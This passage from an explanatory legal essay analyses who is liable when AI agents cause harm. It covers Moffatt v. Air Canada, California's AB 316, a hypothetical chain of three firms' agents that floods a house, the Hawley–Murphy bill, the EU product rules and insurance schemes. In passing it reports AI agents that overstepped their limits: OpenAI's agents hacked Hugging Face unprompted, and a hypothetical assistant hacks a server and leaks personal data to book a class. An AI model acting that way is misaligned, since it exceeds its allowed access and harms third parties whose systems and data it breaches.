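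In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tickets cost $1,630.36 but would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

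In the airline chatbot case, the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all of the site. The airline had argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the technology chief of GovTech Singapore, repeats the popular version of the case, which presents the tribunal's summary as the airline's own argument.

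Decisions of this tribunal do not bind courts, and this one involved a single firm. Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot. If the chatbot had taken the 90-day rule from a travel agency's agent, Air Canada would probably still have owed the refund, because the rule appeared on the airline's site. But the ruling does not address whether the airline could then recover the money from the agency, or whether Moffatt could have sued the agency directly.

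### California's ban on one defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved in October 2025, added the section, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new kind of claim, so an injured person still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, they can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

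In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. As worded, the law seems to deny that defence to all three, at least for their own systems. The bigger gap is that each company can still blame the other two. Company X can argue that company Z's agent did the damage and that X could not have foreseen it, because that argument is about causation rather than autonomy. It is also unclear whether X "used" Z's agent if X never chose it.

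### A burst pipe and three firms

Suppose Nora owns a house in the Californian mountains and goes away for a week in January. She asks firm X's household agent to reduce her heating bill. X's agent passes the task to firm Y's energy agent, which picks firm Z's thermostat agent from an online directory and tells it to use the "minimum setting". Y's agent uses that term for the lowest setting that prevents freezing, but on Z's scale the minimum is off. The pipes freeze and burst, causing $30,000 of water damage.

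X's request, Y's instruction and Z's change to the thermostat are all but-for causes, since the heating would have stayed on if any one of them had not happened. With good delegation records, Nora could prove this quickly, but she would still have to find a legal rule that makes someone liable.

One possibility is agency law, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job (*respondeat superior*). Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats software as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. Nora would therefore have to prove whose instrument each program was, which could work against her because she was using X's agent herself. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, software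 can also form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. If X's agent accepted Y's terms on Nora's behalf, she may be bound by a limit on liability that she never saw.

Agency law also makes it hard to hold X responsible for Y or Z. Nora would have to prove that Y was working under X's control. A firm that only answers requests looks more like an independent contractor, and customers are not normally liable for a contractor's carelessness. Srinivasan argues that *respondeat superior* requires a principal who authorised the specific actions. Under the usual, looser test, an act need only fall within the scope of the job. Even so, the chain of authority from X to Z is broken, because nobody at X had heard of Z.

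A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements that Audita borrows. X plainly owes a duty to its customer Nora, but Z's duty is more doubtful because Z has never heard of her.

A working group of lawyers and technologists in Singapore published a discussion paper on these problems in May 2026. In one of its examples, reported by The Business Times, a personal assistant must sign its user up for a class at midnight but cannot reach her data because a server is down. It hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. A defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, but even that is harder to show when an assistant asked to book a class carries out a cyberattack. It is easier to show in Nora's case, because anyone who sells thermostat software can foresee frozen pipes.

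Her main difficulty is proving negligence. She has to identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken, such as Z's agent requiring a temperature in degrees, and show that it would have prevented the flood. The evidence is in three firms' logs and test results. US courts can order the firms to hand these over, but hiring lawyers and experts to interpret them could cost more than $30,000. If every firm had tested its own agent properly, a court might find none of them negligent.

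A product liability claim concerns a firm's product rather than its conduct. Nora would have to prove that the software counts as a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the flood. US courts are only beginning to accept the first point. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025.

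Z would then rely on the component-parts doctrine, under which the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in someone else's finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the component. Z's agent did what its documentation said. Nora might reply that a "minimum" that means "off" is itself a defect, or at least needs a warning. Otherwise she has to show that the combination was defective and that somebody assembled it. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas here one agent chose another at runtime. If a court decides that neither X nor Y was the assembler, Nora has no product defect claim for the flood, because each of the three components was sound on its own.

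Joint and several liability, which makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, helps with a later stage of the case. Suppose a jury finds X 20% at fault, Y 50% and Z 30%, and Z is bankrupt:

| Outcome | X pays Nora | Y pays Nora | Nora receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | $6,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 |
| Joint and several liability, if Nora collects from X | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
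| No firm was at fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, X can then seek a contribution from Y. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repairs, but not to distress, for which each defendant owes only its own share. The rule protects Nora if Z goes bankrupt, and she does not have to prove exactly how much each firm contributed. She still has to prove that any firm she collects from committed a wrong that contributed to the flood, so the rule does not help her in the last row.

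Srinivasan proposes that legislators choose among joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the "orchestrating" agent is primarily responsible. The presumption would give Nora an obvious defendant, but the law would have to define "orchestrating" carefully. The word could describe X's agent, which started the chain, or Y's agent, which chose Z's and gave it the ambiguous instruction.

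### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill responds to hacking by AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, to those who build and run agents.

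The existing law is poorly suited to these incidents. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to hack anything. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in its present form for such cases.

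MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes two routes to liability under the bill:

| | Operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| Mental state | The operator "knowingly" runs an agent that "recklessly" causes the damage | The developer knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities |
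| Consequence | Liability under provisions of the CFAA | Criminal and civil liability |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

The operator's test is odd if "recklessly" describes the agent, because a person is reckless by consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear what that would mean for software. Hawley described the idea differently in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where users would be liable for deploying agents recklessly. That version is easier to apply because it concerns what a person knew and did. Singapore's courts also considered a person's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a faulty trading program made deals at 250 times the market price. They looked at what the programmer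 had intended. But that program always followed its instructions exactly, whereas an AI agent can do things its developers never considered.

Accounts of the bill also differ on the standard for developers. In the article, Hawley wrote of prosecuting companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime. The other wording, "had reason to know", is closer to ordinary carelessness, a low threshold for a bill that could send executives to prison, according to Murphy.

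The difference may soon stop mattering in practice for the largest companies. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known it was possible. If courts agree, most cases against developers will depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. For instance, a court would have to decide whether a locked-down test environment was enough or whether the developer should also have had someone watching it.

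The bill would not help Nora, whose pipes burst without any hacking, or a customer of the oversold warehouse. It could also be hard to apply to a chain of agents. If Z's agent had broken into the electricity company's server to check Nora's tariff, Z might be liable as its developer, but X could hardly have "knowingly" run an agent it had never heard of. Unless the final text deals with delegation, a firm might be safer from liability not finding out which agents its own agent was using.

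### The dispute over the bill

Hawley mainly argues that agents are products, and that companies will build them more carefully if they have to pay for the damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison vividly shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing element of intent, because an employee who did those things would have meant to do them.

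According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thinks the need to prove intent can limit the use of criminal law when an AI agent causes harm, but state tort law and consumer-protection law can already cover some of these cases. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* adds that Ohm proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an agent attacks a computer. He also proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths.

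Several Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, predicts that the bill would discourage development and compares it to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison fits a user who orders an agent to hack a bank, though even then most people would expect some safeguards. It does not fit the Hugging Face attack, because no one ordered the agent to carry it out.

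Bailey's objection is stronger. He doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event also warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act. Both objections mainly concern the criminal part of the bill and would not rule out a civil duty to maintain reasonable safeguards.

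The White House prefers voluntary safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The bill is not law, and accounts differ on whether the senators have introduced it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". Graham (2026) wrote the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. RedState described it as unlikely to pass in the current Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

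Other proposals would make civil claims easier. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). That would remove the first obstacle to Nora's product claim. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

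Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access and unfair-competition laws, according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI is contesting the suit. AB 316 should prevent the company from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but the non-profit still has to meet the other requirements of those laws.

### The European Union's product rules

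Nora would find it easier to bring a claim in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Each member state has to write the new rules into its own law.

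Suppose the house is in Austria and the three firms released their agents under the new rules. Nora still has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But under the directive, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order X to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require X to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when it consists of a few million lines of logs.

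If she still cannot prove her case directly, the court may have to presume part of it:

| What Nora establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
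| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most useful for chains of agents, because Nora could argue that nobody outside the three firms can reconstruct how "minimum" came to mean "off". She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and a flooded house and a complicated system are not enough by themselves to show that.

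The rules also directly address cases involving several firms. Software or a digital service can be a component if its connection to a product is within the manufacturer's control, and that control can include consenting to a connection someone else makes. If X designed its agent to call on others, Nora could argue that X consented to Y's and Z's involvement, although no court has yet had the chance to decide this. Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. X also cannot reduce what it owes Nora by showing that an outsider's act contributed to the damage along with the defect.

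X might still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That defence looks weak for an ambiguous word, but better for the assistant that hacked a server to book a class.

The directive covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A warehouse customer whose order never came has suffered none of these harms, and RubyGems is not an individual. The duty to disclose also covers only existing evidence, so a court cannot order Y to produce a log of its agent's choice of Z if Y never kept one. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence easier to prove, including in some claims outside the directive, but withdrew it in 2025.

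### Owners, registers and insurers

Some proposals would make a claimant's success depend less on working out which agent did what. At Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain take medieval English animal law as their model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them:

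| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of people have modified: largely tolerated |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as software that ranks emergency patients: closer regulation, and an owner who can be liable | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents: kept away from anything dangerous |

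To make owners easier to find, Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that list an agent's owner, identity, permissions and capabilities. The magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents seem more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them and identified them within days of the disclosure.

Owner liability works well when one agent does the damage, because the victim does not have to explain why it misbehaved. It works less well for Nora, because all three owners can say that their agent followed its instructions and that the harm came from the combination. A legislature could make every owner in the chain jointly liable without proof of fault. X would then be liable for harm involving strangers' agents, and would probably let its own agent deal only with firms it had checked. This would make agents less flexible, but it might prevent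 some floods.

The Business Times column warns that liability without fault creates a moral hazard, since a company that tests thoroughly faces the same payout as one that does not. This seems mistaken as a general objection. Suppose X can spend $1 million on testing that would reduce the harm its agent is likely to cause from $5 million to $2 million. If X has to pay for all the harm, testing reduces its total expected cost from $5 million to $3 million, so it has a financial reason to test. The objection does hold against a common fund to which every firm contributes the same amount, however its agents behave.

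Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission create a registry of trusted agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill was introduced in July as S. 5051. The registry would cover sellers of agent software and help people establish human ownership of an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. Under the draft bill, agents would also owe a duty of loyalty to their users, according to a one-page summary from Warner's office (2026).

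A register of sellers would have shown Nora who sold the thermostat agent, but not which instance acted or what Y's agent had told it. The duty of loyalty would protect Nora as a user, but not a neighbour whose flat the water also reached. A swarm like the one at RubyGems would have no reason to register unless websites turned unregistered agents away.

Insurance can compensate a victim before anyone establishes what caused the loss. Nora's home insurer might pay for the burst pipe first and then decide whether to seek repayment from the three firms. It would face the same problems of proof, but it has lawyers and enough similar claims to notice that one firm's agents keep appearing in them.

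The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs US nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators pay into a shared pool, up to a limit. The insurance also covers suppliers and others who may be liable, so victims have less need to identify the one company responsible. Weinstock similarly suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds for agents that nobody can trace.

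AI would be harder to insure than reactors or houses. Keith reports that the technology changes quickly and that different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. Insurers usually depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but if a thousand firms run their agents on one model, a fault in it could produce a thousand claims in a week.

Mandatory traceability would make causation easier to prove, but it would still have to be proved. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every hand-off between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Such a log would show whether Y's agent had written "minimum" or "minimum safe temperature", but not whether Y or Z should have prevented the misunderstanding. A legislature could strengthen the duty by presuming fault when a firm has no log. The EU's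 presumption is similar, but it penalises a failure to disclose evidence rather than a failure to create it.

### Who pays in the end

Contracts can shift the cost after a court has assigned it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If X built its household agent on that provider's model, X may have to bear the loss even if the model caused the misunderstanding.

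Such terms do not normally bind people who never agreed to them, such as the neighbour with the wet ceiling. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under it, so Nora would keep her claim whatever terms she or her agent had accepted. But the directive mostly leaves firms free to divide the cost among themselves, and a start-up that rents a model from a much larger company has little power to negotiate. If the provider's terms have passed the risk to X and X cannot pay, Nora may win her case but still have to pay for the repairs herself.
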